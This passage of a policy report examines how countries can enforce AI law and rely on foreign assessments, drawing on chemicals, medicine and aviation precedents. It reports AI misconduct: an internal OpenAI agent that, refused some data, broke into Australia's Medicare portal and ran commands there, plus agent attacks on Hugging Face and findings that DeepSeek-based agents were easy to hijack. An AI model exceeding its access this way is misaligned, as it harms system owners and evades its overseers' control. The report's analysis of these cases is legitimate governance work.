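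| Can it write convincing scams? | Partly | Local languages, banks and forms of payment |
| Does it treat people fairly? | Seldom | Caste, ethnicity and other local grounds of discrimination |
| Is its advice accurate for local users? | Seldom | Local medical guidance, laws and facts |
| Does the product comply with domestic law? | No, though some of the underlying facts may | The statute, and how the company uses the product |
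| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | No | What the country stands to lose and how well it could recover |

Real decisions usually involve several of these questions. Suppose a Kenyan bank wants to use DeepSeek V4 Pro to answer customers in Kiswahili and move money between their accounts. CAISI found in 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack. The central bank can use that finding, but CAISI tested an earlier model, so somebody should repeat the test on V4 Pro, whose weights are public. The central bank would still need its own evidence on whether the product recognises scams in Kiswahili and whether the bank handles customers' data lawfully, neither of which CAISI tested because US officials did not need to know.

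## How domestic law goes unenforced

Even if Kenya's central bank gathered its own evidence that the chatbot was breaking the law, customers would be no safer until somebody forced a change. Enforcement requires a legal duty, a way to notice a breach, evidence, a formal finding, and a sanction that the offender cannot ignore.

Each step of enforcement is harder when the offender is a foreign developer. The duty may bind the Kenyan bank but not DeepSeek. The breach may happen on a server abroad, and the records that would prove it may be there too. Proving a violation may depend on a technical question that nobody in the ministry can answer, and the developer may have no local office or bank account for a court to reach.

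Where a duty exists, the probability P that a breach ends in a sanction that the firm actually pays is:

P = n × e × f × s

Here n is the chance that somebody notices the breach, e the chance that the authority then obtains enough evidence, f the chance that it reaches a finding, and s the chance that the sanction reaches the firm. A firm that cares only about money will comply if P times the fine exceeds its gain from the breach.

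If n is 0.3, e is 0.5, f is 0.8 and s is 0.5, P is 6 per cent, and a $10 million fine has an expected cost to the firm of $600,000. Skilled testers who raise e to 0.9 would increase the expected cost to $1.08 million. But if the firm has no local assets and s is only 0.05, the expected cost is $108,000 even with the skilled testers. Testing capacity mostly raises e, and sometimes n, but does not affect s or the size of the fine. The maximum fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which would be negligible for a frontier developer even if P were 1.

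### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

The fullest record of the first link is the mapping by Schwab and colleagues. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read the statutes, decrees, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty middle powers. They looked for provisions on general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task) that dealt with assessing large-scale risks, evaluation and verification, prohibitions and the monitoring of them, or reporting serious incidents. For each provision they recorded who bears the duty, whether it is binding and what happens if somebody ignores it. They recorded a provision as absent only after completing a predefined search, and outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

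They found 382 provisions in 101 legal and policy documents. Arranged by the links of the chain, the main results are:

| Link | What the mapping found |
|---|---|
| Duty | 22 per cent of provisions are in binding law, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own |
| Noticing | 56 per cent of 127 prohibitions name no means of detecting a breach, and ten jurisdictions have no duty of their own to report serious incidents |
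| Evidence | 90 of 136 evaluation provisions record self-assessment, and fewer than a quarter of risk-assessment provisions require anyone to send the result to a named authority |
| Finding | Eleven jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's can act on what it finds |
| Sanction | 19 of 27 provisions on reporting incidents state no consequence for staying silent |

Provision for detecting violations is weaker than the table suggests. Of the prohibitions that mention detection, more than half rely on the regulated company to monitor itself, and another 30 per cent do not say who should monitor it. Only 14 per cent name an outsider, such as the police in Taiwan or a returning officer in Singapore, which amounts to about eight of all 127 prohibitions. Absolute bans are the strictest rules but the least likely to provide for detection, with 27 of the 39 naming no means of it. Schwab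 and colleagues explain that these bans tend to appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or reputation, whereas conditional bans usually belong to a regime that already has supervisors.

The paper is less clear about duties on developers. Its abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but its evaluation section counts Article 30 of the Korean Act as a binding provision that applies to the company that built the model. The safer conclusion is that only the EU backs such a duty with a large fine.

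The mapping leaves out national security law and most laws that apply to every technology, including ordinary privacy and consumer statutes, so 22 per cent is not the share of all applicable law that is binding. Its categories come partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps the EU's rules look complete. It is a draft and records what documents require rather than what people do.

Guidance can bind firms in practice even when it is not legally binding. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank can lose its licence for ignoring the Central Bank's AI guidance, although the guidance is formally soft law. Regulators with this kind of power do not need a new statute, but they have it only over firms they already supervise. All the enforceable sectoral provisions in the mapping apply to systems running inside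 supervised organisations. Kenya's central bank could therefore probably make the Kenyan bank withdraw the chatbot, but it would have no comparable power over DeepSeek.

### The Medicare portal

A state may fail to notice a breach of its own systems, as Australia learned in September 2026. OpenAI had assigned medical spending research to an internal agent that lacked the safeguards of its public models. On 18 June, early on 19 June in Australia, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

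The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. OpenAI later wrote that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

No Australian authority noticed the breach. OpenAI found it during a review of billions of evaluation and training runs, which it started after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. It had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not tell the government until 10 September, 84 days after the breach. It emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public, and staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September with the help of penetration testers, who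 look for weaknesses by attacking a system with its owner's permission. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised that the inquiry would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government has published its review's recommendations but not its findings, so the public still doesn't know the answer. The timeline shows that once Australia knew where to look, it could verify the flaw in its own server within five days, including a weekend, which is work any competent security team can do. Examining the server could not have shown what OpenAI had asked the agent to do, which safeguards the company had removed, or whether other runs had tried the same thing. OpenAI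 held those records, and its email offered a briefing and "supporting evidence". The state learned of the breach from the company it might have wanted to investigate, and depended on that company for much of the evidence.

Testing OpenAI's public models beforehand would probably not have helped, because the agent was internal. A tester would have had to obtain that version and then think to check whether it would break into a statistics website when refused a file.

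Accounts differ on whether the agent's actions were illegal. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that it broke no current law, while Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), citing the Associated Press, calls the question unclear. Nobody has tested the question, and the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime. The government, which owned the server, could have made a report. A prosecution would still have been difficult, because offences of this kind usually require a person who meant to gain unauthorised access, and OpenAI maintains that it did not intend its models' actions.

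The delay in reporting was apparently lawful too. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament in October that companies currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, and both welcomed a legal duty, according to Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*. An ordinary duty might not have covered the case. Schwab and colleagues count reporting rules that apply to death, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious violations of rights, but Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A rule about personal data would not have covered it either, since OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen any. Only a duty to report near misses, or any unauthorised access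 by an AI agent, would clearly have applied. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report near misses in their sample.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of the review. It plans to create a regulator that can fine companies, and to set standards that would require developers to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent assessments and report incidents quickly. The review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, as quoted in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny, though press accounts describe it as settled. Ministers are also studying an offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by AI systems. None of this is law yet, and the government expects to put a bill before parliament in 2027. It has not announced the size of the fines.

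White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI apologised to members of parliament and described new internal controls. HeadTopics expects no further consequences for the company. But if the law passes as described, the AI Safety Institute will give the regulator technical expertise. Australia would then have testers whose findings could lead to a penalty, a connection that Schwab and colleagues found only in the EU.

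### Blocking a service

A government that cannot examine a model can still block the service. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed a day later. Officials did not need access to xAI's model because anyone could see the sexualised images it produced. A regulator must prove a breach to impose a fine, but after a block, the company must persuade the regulator that it has fixed the problem before it can return to the market.

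Both countries restored access within about three weeks, Indonesia in return for X's written commitment. X had restricted Grok's editing of pictures of real people in the meantime, but British regulators were also investigating, so the change cannot be attributed to the blocks alone. Italy achieved something similar in 2023, when its data protection authority, which had not tested the model, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training.

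Blocking an AI system works best when people can do without it. If hospitals and ministries rely on a model, blocking it may hurt them more than the developer, and the developer will know that. Users can get around a block with a virtual private network, which hides their location, and a government cannot block an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Blocking also can't prevent a case like the Medicare breach. OpenAI was running the agent for its own purposes, so the agent would still have reached the portal in June even if Australia had banned ChatGPT in May.

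### The European Union's powers

The AI Act gives the EU's AI Office more specific powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the Office can require a developer to hand over documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and demand access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

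A developer that refuses access or ignores such a measure can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $600 million, about 30,000 times the Korean one.

There is little enforcement record so far. A case normally begins with requests for information, and the company has a right to reply before any fine, so a penalty was unlikely in the first four months. To prepare, the Office has sought outside help with five kinds of systemic risk. METR has a contract to support the Office's methods for assessing loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The Commission has also promised to fund a shared European evaluation capacity by 2027. The Office is the only evaluation body in the mapping with power to act, and it is buying some of the expertise it needs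 to do so.

Enforcement in Europe has weaknesses too. The Act requires developers of the riskiest models to carry out adversarial testing, which means trying to make a model misbehave, but they can do it themselves. The detailed instructions are in a code of practice that binds only the companies that signed it, and there is still no harmonised standard, an official technical standard that companies could follow to show compliance. Developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but they could dispute whether that rules out a gap like the 29 days between OpenAI's record of the Medicare breach and its email. Schwab and colleagues also found that no AI institute in their sample, including the AI Office, has a stated duty to watch for breaches of the prohibitions.

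### Data-transfer law and trade pressure

Even a ministry with testers and legal powers may be unable to get the evidence it needs. The US Stored Communications Act generally bars covered online services from giving the content of users' messages directly to a foreign government. A foreign authority can ask the American government for help under a legal assistance treaty, but the process is slow. Britain and Australia have agreements that let them send orders straight to American companies, but only in cases of serious crime, so a regulator investigating whether a chatbot misled consumers could not use them.

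This barrier concerns only what users wrote and received, and it is unsettled how far the Act covers conversations with a chatbot. It does not stop a company from sharing its own test results or letting officials query its model. But in August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, warned more than a dozen technology companies that weakening Americans' privacy or security to satisfy a foreign government could break US law. A cautious company could cite that warning when refusing a request, whether or not it applied.

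Trade pressure affects whether a government tries to enforce its law. In February 2025 President Trump told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign fines, taxes and rules aimed at American technology companies. That June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. No AI law was involved, but a ministry deciding whether to fine an American AI developer could easily conclude that it risks similar retaliation. Dias lists fear of diplomatic backlash and a lack of political will among the obstacles to AI assessment in developing countries. Her list draws partly on interviews with practitioners, so it shows that people in the field see the problem, but it doesn't measure how many cases governments have dropped because of it.

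Larger jurisdictions sometimes enforce their laws despite the risk of retaliation. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to researchers seeking data. Later that month the United States imposed visa bans on a former European commissioner, Thierry Breton, and four campaigners. Australia already had disputes with Washington and American technology companies over its ban on social media for children under 16. Those disputes may have made Australian ministers less eager to pursue OpenAI over a breach they considered minor, but there is no direct evidence of that, and the ministers later announced a regulator with power over American developers.

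### Is the problem expertise or authority?

Enforcement can fail for many reasons, so more testers might not solve much. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the gap outside the EU is "in authority rather than in capability". They are right about authority, because the non-EU institutes they examined could not compel a developer to do anything. The clearest example is Britain, whose testers reportedly got around the safeguards on Fable 5 before its launch. Greater skill would not have given them the power to delay the launch.

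The mapping cannot show that other countries have the capability, though, because its researchers recorded the powers each body holds on paper. They acknowledge that they did not measure staff, budgets or technical skill. The mapping counts Canada, like Britain, as having an evaluation body, even though Canada's institute has no record of running a model in the Network's published tests. The phrase "authority rather than capability" describes Britain well but remains an assumption for Canada or India.

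Fines against technology companies seem to support Schwab and colleagues. In March 2024 the French competition authority fined Google €250 million for breaking commitments to news publishers, partly because Google had trained its chatbot Bard on their articles without telling them. The authority had to establish what Google had done with the articles and whom it had informed, which did not require testing Bard. The Commission's case against X likewise depended on the platform's design and conduct.

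The Dutch data protection authority did not need a laboratory to fine Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million in September 2024 for collecting photographs of people's faces from the internet. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. France had fined the company €20 million in 2022 and added €5.2 million the next year because it had not complied. Both regulators had the evidence and the legal power to act, but they could not make a company without European offices obey.

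But regulators bring the cases they can prove, so a list of fines imposed without testing cannot show how many breaches went unpunished because nobody could test. It shows only that regulators can enforce some laws without testers, namely those about a company's conduct, such as what data it collected, what it told people and whether it kept a promise. Whether a model breaches a law against helping someone build a weapon depends on what the model can do, so without a test, e in the formula is close to zero unless the developer confesses.

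Most binding law on general-purpose AI currently restricts how people use a system, not what the system can do. In the mapping, 90 prohibitions concern use and 24 concern capabilities. About half of the prohibitions on use are binding, but only a fifth of those on capabilities are. No prohibition specifies the capability level at which it takes effect, and most provisions that require a safety test do not define failure. Even a ministry with excellent evaluators would therefore have few binding rules on capabilities to enforce, and no agreed score at which a model breaks one.

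The little evidence available suggests that politics explains the lack of rules, though the cause may instead be a lack of expertise, since a parliament may avoid duties that its officials cannot check. An expert on Canada told Schwab and colleagues that the government prefers sectoral rules because it wants to commercialise AI. Chilean experts said that universities, companies and civil society groups had all opposed the government's AI bill at public hearings, and that the administration that took office in March 2026 had not supported it. This evidence comes from a few interviews about two countries, neither of which is among the poorest in the sample.

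Under the laws now in force, weak enforcement is due less to missing expertise than to missing duties, late notice and sanctions that do not reach the offender. Expertise would matter more if parliaments passed the bills already before them. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have all drafted mandatory assessment duties for AI providers, and Kenya's bill would create a commissioner with enforcement powers and accredited auditors. The commissioner would have the authority that Schwab and colleagues find missing almost everywhere, but would need people who could tell whether a developer's assessment was true.

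## Accepting foreign certificates: mutual recognition and reliance

A commissioner who lacks such people could accept an assessment from abroad instead. Regulators of chemicals, medicines and aircraft do this every day. The legal forms they use differ mainly in how much of the decision the accepting state gives up:

| Legal form | What the state accepts from abroad | What it still decides |
|---|---|---|
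| Recognition of certificates | A finished certificate, with the same effect as a domestic one | Almost nothing, except in an emergency |
| Equivalence | Compliance with foreign rules that it considers as strict as its own | Which foreign rules qualify |
| Recognition of assessment bodies | The work of foreign laboratories that test against its own rules | The rules, and which laboratories to trust |
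| Acceptance of data | Test results | What the results mean and whether to allow the product |
| Reliance | Another authority's findings, as evidence | The whole decision |

Recognition is mutual when each side accepts the other's results. A state can also accept foreign results without having its own accepted in return. Small countries often do this, because a manufacturer may not pay for a separate approval to reach a small market.

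### Chemicals: one test, many regulators

Before a company can sell a new pesticide, regulators want to know what it does to skin, fish and unborn animals. Without an agreement between countries, the company might have to repeat the same animal experiments for each one. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has prevented much of this repetition since 1981 through its Mutual Acceptance of Data system.

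Under the OECD's system for mutual acceptance of data on chemicals, governments agree on guidelines for running each experiment. Laboratories follow them under Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules on staff, equipment and records. National inspectors visit the laboratories, and officials from other countries periodically review the inspectors' work. Authorities in every participating country must then accept the data, according to *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals*, a case study from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). All 38 OECD members take part, as do Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand.

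The OECD's *Chemical safety and biosafety* page currently estimates that Mutual Acceptance of Data saves about €410 million a year and adds that the system reduces animal testing. The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimated savings of €309 million, 75 per cent more than the OECD's 2010 estimate. The 2019 figure covers all of the OECD's work on chemical safety, so it is not strictly comparable with the current one. Both figures are the OECD's estimates of the value of its own work.

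Participating countries accept one another's measurements but make their own decisions. If a laboratory in Brazil finds the concentration at which a pesticide kills half the fish in a tank, a Japanese regulator has to accept the number but can still ban the pesticide to protect Japanese rivers. A ministry could likewise accept a British record of how far an AI model got into a simulated network, then decide for itself whether its hospitals could withstand a similar attack.

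Before routinely accepting foreign certificates, governments would need to agree on test settings, such as the token limit, and have inspectors check the evaluators. Chemists have an easier task because a pesticide has the same molecules in every country and every year.

### Medicines: using another regulator's files

The World Health Organization (WHO) promotes reliance, a looser form of cooperation. A relying regulator gives significant weight to another regulator's assessments, as Sillo (2024) puts it in slides for the WHO, but does not have to follow them.

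One example is the WHO's *Collaborative procedure in the assessment and accelerated national registration of pharmaceutical products* (2018). A manufacturer that has approval from a strict regulator, such as the European Medicines Agency, applies to a participating country with essentially the same dossier. It also agrees to let national officials read the strict regulator's full assessment and inspection reports, which they promise to keep confidential. The officials check that the product is the same and aim to decide within 90 days, and they can refuse to register it.

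A similar procedure for diagnostic tests has 41 participating authorities. According to the WHO, they had registered 38 products through it, in an average of 71 days. Thirty-eight products is a modest total for 41 authorities, and the speed of the decisions is little evidence that they were right.

The WHO also assesses regulators, so that a small ministry does not have to decide alone which foreign authorities to trust. In 2023, it listed the first regulators under its current scheme, those of South Korea, Singapore and Switzerland.

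The WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) advises national authorities to use other regulators' work whenever possible and to concentrate on tasks that nobody abroad can do for them, such as watching for side effects, checking what shops sell and overseeing local factories. IMDRF (2026), the international forum of medical device regulators, recommends reliance for devices too, because regulators, companies and assessment bodies are all short of resources. An AI regulator could likewise use a foreign report on a model's hacking skills and assign its own staff to test the model in local languages and handle complaints.

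AI regulators would struggle to get the access to confidential reports that drug regulators have under this arrangement. A drug company lets officials read the reports because it cannot sell the medicine without their approval. Most countries let a developer launch a chatbot without approval, so the developer has little reason to share its files. A ministry could give it one, without licensing every chatbot, by requiring the files before hospitals or government departments buy the product.

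### IT security: countries that issue and countries that accept

The Common Criteria are international rules for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A developer writes down what its product protects against, and a licensed laboratory tests whether it does. A national body supervises the laboratory and issues a certificate, which the other members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept.

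The arrangement divides its members into those that issue certificates and those that only accept them. In August 2026 the Common Criteria website listed 18 of each. India, Malaysia and Qatar were among the issuers, while Denmark, Finland, New Zealand and the United Kingdom only accepted certificates. The numbers may have changed since, because the ICCC's *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony* was due on 29 September.

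Britain stopped issuing certificates on 1 October 2019. *Common Criteria*, published by the NCSC, the country's cybersecurity agency, explains that British companies showed little demand for certification and that running a national scheme was no longer a good use of resources. Britain still accepts foreign certificates and helps to write the requirements behind them. In 2023 it founded its AI institute. A country can therefore depend on others for one kind of assessment and lead in another, so an AI arrangement with two classes of member would not have to divide rich countries from poor ones.

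The arrangement grades assessments by thoroughness from level 1 to level 7. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, recognition normally stops at level 2, though it can reach level 4 if the laboratory used requirements written by an international technical group. If a German body issues a level 5 certificate without using such requirements, other members need only treat it as level 2. Governments have thus agreed to trust one another's routine checks more readily than the deeper ones, on which the most sensitive buyers depend. If AI certification follows the same pattern, states will recognise certificates for labelling or basic security long before certificates for biological risk.

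A Common Criteria certificate also covers a particular version of a product and the claims its developer chose to make, so a valid certificate may cover only narrow claims. A ministry that accepted such certificates for AI systems would have to read the claims before relying on a certificate.

### Aviation: the Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, the authority in the manufacturer's home country certifies the design, and authorities elsewhere validate the certificate, usually after a lighter review. In 2011 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) agreed to rely on each other's tests and decisions "to the maximum extent practicable", according to Claims Journal's *Boeing 737 MAX to Fly Again in Europe, Angering Some Crash Relatives* (2021). AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that EASA's director, Patrick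 Ky, later told the European Parliament that the agreement had steadily reduced his agency's role in American projects.

In June 2012 Boeing applied to the FAA and EASA to certify the 737 MAX, the latest version of a 1960s design. The MAX added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. EASA's team concentrated on the new features that others had pointed out, such as the engines, spoilers and cockpit displays. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately drawn the agency's attention to MCAS as new or critical.

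The FAA did not understand MCAS well either. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, found that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to a unit of Boeing staff. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently, and its office overseeing Boeing may have had too few specialists. During certification Boeing made MCAS much more aggressive without updating all the safety documents. According to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019), the review found that Boeing had withheld key information from pilots and regulators. EASA relied on the FAA, which relied on Boeing, so an omission by Boeing affected all three.

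In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA issued emergency instructions for pilots on 7 November, and EASA endorsed and published them the same day. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, EASA on 12 March, and Canada and the United States on 13 March. Fortune (2019) reported that Britain and Australia had broken with convention by acting while the FAA still saw no safety problem.

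EASA could ground the aircraft without understanding the software in detail, because evidence suggested that the two crashes had similar causes. Deciding whether to let it fly again was much harder. According to EASA (2020), about 20 experts worked on this for about 20 months, which is up to 33 years of full-time work for one person. They reviewed the whole flight control system and found a wiring fault, unrelated to MCAS, that could have moved the horizontal tail without a command. The original certification should have eliminated this fault.

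EASA cleared the aircraft in January 2021, after the United States, Brazil and Canada. According to AIN, Ky said that his staff had tested the aircraft themselves, in the air and in simulators, rather than relying on others' results. But according to EASA's technical report, the agency relied partly on other authorities' tests for one type of failure, because the pandemic had limited its pilots' access to Boeing's simulator.

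The case is a warning about reliance, but it does not show that every country should certify its own aircraft, since most authorities could not spend 20 months on one aircraft model. They could still examine a few features that the certifier had not pointed out, which would make their mistakes less dependent on the certifier's. An AI ministry that receives an assessment from London or Washington could take the same precaution by choosing one claim at random and asking for the records behind it. A useful agreement would also protect the ministry's right to suspend a product without first proving the original assessment wrong.

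### What AI laws accept

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act lets assessment bodies in other countries certify high-risk AI systems for the European market. The EU must first have an agreement with the country, and the body must meet the requirements for European bodies or an equivalent standard. A laboratory in Nairobi could qualify, which would give its staff income and practice. Kenya is free to accept European certificates without an agreement, but Article 39 would not help it check European products.

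Few AI systems would need the laboratory's services. The Act lets developers assess most high-risk systems themselves, including those for hiring and lending. It requires outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already needed it. General-purpose models fall outside Article 39 because the AI Office supervises their developers directly, so a certificate under the article would not show whether such a model could help someone attack a power station.

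The EU has recognition agreements with Switzerland, Japan, the United States and several other countries, but they cover only listed types of product and predate the AI Act. The Swiss agreement shows how fragile recognition can be. In May 2021, as talks on a wider treaty with Switzerland were failing, the EU did not update the chapter on medical devices. Swiss device manufacturers then had to meet the same requirements as companies from any other non-EU country, though nothing suggested that Swiss testing had got worse.

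Asian governments have taken different approaches. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires conformity assessment for high-risk systems, and the country's general law on standards allows it to recognise foreign results through agreements. South Korea's AI Basic Act lets a company meet some of its duties for high-impact AI by taking equivalent steps under other Korean laws, but does not give foreign certificates the same effect. Singapore and the United States have compared their voluntary guidelines and published a table of the matching parts. A company can use the table to avoid answering the same question twice, but neither government has to accept the other's conclusion.

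### Trade rules and American agreements

Under the World Trade Organization's (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members should accept foreign conformity assessments "whenever possible", even if the procedures differ from their own. The accepting government must be satisfied that those procedures give equivalent assurance. It can check the foreign body's competence, for example through its accreditation, and can accept results only from bodies that the exporting country names. Members should also be willing to negotiate mutual recognition if another member asks.

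The WTO rule therefore leaves the judgement to the importing country, although a ministry without expertise may struggle to defend a refusal. The agreement also covers only goods. A robot is a good, but a chatbot hosted abroad looks more like a service, and the WTO's services agreement merely permits members to recognise foreign licences and certificates. However, a member that recognises one country's certificates must give other countries a fair chance to show that theirs deserve the same treatment.

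Recent American trade deals leave less room for judgement. In a joint statement of July 2025, Indonesia agreed to accept the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) certificates and prior marketing authorisations for medical devices and medicines, as well as cars built to American safety standards. Argentina went further in a framework that November, promising to require no additional conformity assessment for American goods that meet American or international requirements.

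Neither text mentions tests of AI models, but the commitments cover some AI systems because the FDA has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI. If Indonesia applies its promise in full, its health ministry will have to accept an American decision about software that reads X-rays, even if the developer tested it mainly on American patients. The software may work equally well on Indonesian patients, but the commitment makes it harder for the ministry to insist on the evidence of this that it would normally ask for before approval.

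Other trade agreements restrict access to technical evidence. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars governments from demanding source code, or the algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of selling software. Regulators may still ask for them in a specific investigation. It is unclear whether a model's parameters count as source code, but a Canadian law requiring white-box access to every model before release would probably be challenged under this rule.

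### Private verifiers

Some American lawmakers want private organisations to assess AI under government supervision. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. The attorney general would also have been able to withdraw a body's designation. Certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their models.

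Fathom's *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026) reports that several states have since enacted laws that name "independent verification organizations", as does the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress. Fathom is a non-profit that campaigns for such organisations and accepts no money from AI companies. It argues that independent evaluation is more valuable if countries' systems can work together, and it commissioned more than 50 interviews to find out which places are ready. The interviewees came from Australia, Brussels, Canada, France, Singapore and the United Kingdom, all of which already have a body in the Network, so the interviews provide little evidence about countries that would mainly accept foreign certificates.

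A private verifier could help such countries, especially if it tested in several languages and sold its services where no government institute operates. It would also create a risk that appeared in the 737 MAX case, where an international review found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made decisions on the FAA's behalf. Verifiers outside the developer would face less of that pressure, but developers who pay for certificates can still take their business to a more lenient verifier. The review said that delegating even a large share of certification work need not compromise safety if the authority stays engaged and supervises it properly.

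A foreign ministry should therefore examine the verifier's licence before accepting the certificate. It needs to know who can withdraw the licence, whether the licensing office employs anyone who can repeat a test, and whether a verifier has ever given a client a failing result. It should also check what the certificate does under American law. If its main purpose is to protect a developer from lawsuits in California, it may not cover harm to people in Peru.

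### Certifying jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify jurisdictions instead of companies. The organisation would set minimum standards for how governments oversee AI and check whether each government met them. Participating states would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They might also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions.

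In aviation, the FAA already rates foreign countries on whether their authorities meet international standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add new flights to the United States. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored its rating in September 2023. A low rating affects every airline in the country, even the careful ones, which gives the whole industry a reason to press for better supervision.

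Certifying jurisdictions instead of individual models would greatly reduce the work for a small state, which could trust one review of how Washington supervises AI. But a well-regarded regulator can miss a fault. The international review noted that the American system had produced an "exemplary safety record", with only one airline passenger death in the United States in more than ten years. Any reasonable inspection in 2017 would have given the FAA top marks, the same year it certified the 737 MAX.

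A bigger problem is that the trade penalty works only if the countries imposing it can do without the products. If the United States refused inspection, middle powers would have to give up American AI or abandon the rule, and most would abandon the rule. The 2023 plan therefore depends on the largest markets joining early, which current politics makes unlikely. CEPA reports that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman has called for an American-led forum to set standards and that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supports an American standards body. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, doubts that any single outside evaluator could set standards for the world.

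### Whether EU rules protect other countries anyway

A country might get some protection without signing an agreement if developers changed their products for the EU and sold the same products everywhere, as many companies did with European privacy law. Schwab and colleagues report arguments on both sides about whether the same will happen with AI.

Christoph (2026) doubts that European AI rules will raise standards in other markets as privacy law did. Privacy law made companies rebuild their systems for storing and processing data, and once they had paid for that, they had no reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. An AI developer can sell the same model in every market and change only the paperwork, which costs very little. European customers can get full risk assessments while customers elsewhere get the legal minimum. Christoph allows an exception for frontier models, where European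 rules might force changes to the model itself if officials specify them early enough.

Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the whole model. Customising a model for each market would be expensive, so the code becomes the worldwide minimum for companies that have signed it.

Which argument applies depends on where a company puts the safeguard. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with nerve agents, it would have to maintain and test a second version to offer a weaker safeguard in Brazil. That would cost money and gain the developer almost nothing, so Iradukunda is probably right about such measures. Filters outside the model are easier to vary by country. When X restricted Grok in January 2026, it blocked some image requests only in countries where the images were illegal, so countries without such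 laws got less protection.

Safety documents are the easiest part of compliance to keep within Europe. Signatories to the code send detailed safety reports to the AI Office but have to publish only summaries, and only when publication helps to deal with a systemic risk. A ministry in Santiago may therefore benefit from a European safeguard without being able to confirm that it exists or works in Chilean Spanish.

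Chile could ask the European Commission for the evidence behind a certificate. Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. As in the WHO's procedure for medicines, Chile would receive the foreign regulator's files rather than only a certificate, though the AI Office would first need to have useful files to share.

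### The conditions for reliance and how far AI meets them

The established systems have several conditions in common, and AI meets few of them in full:

| Condition | Where it held | AI today |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors use the same method | OECD test guidelines | Partly: some shared software and joint tests, but no agreed standard |
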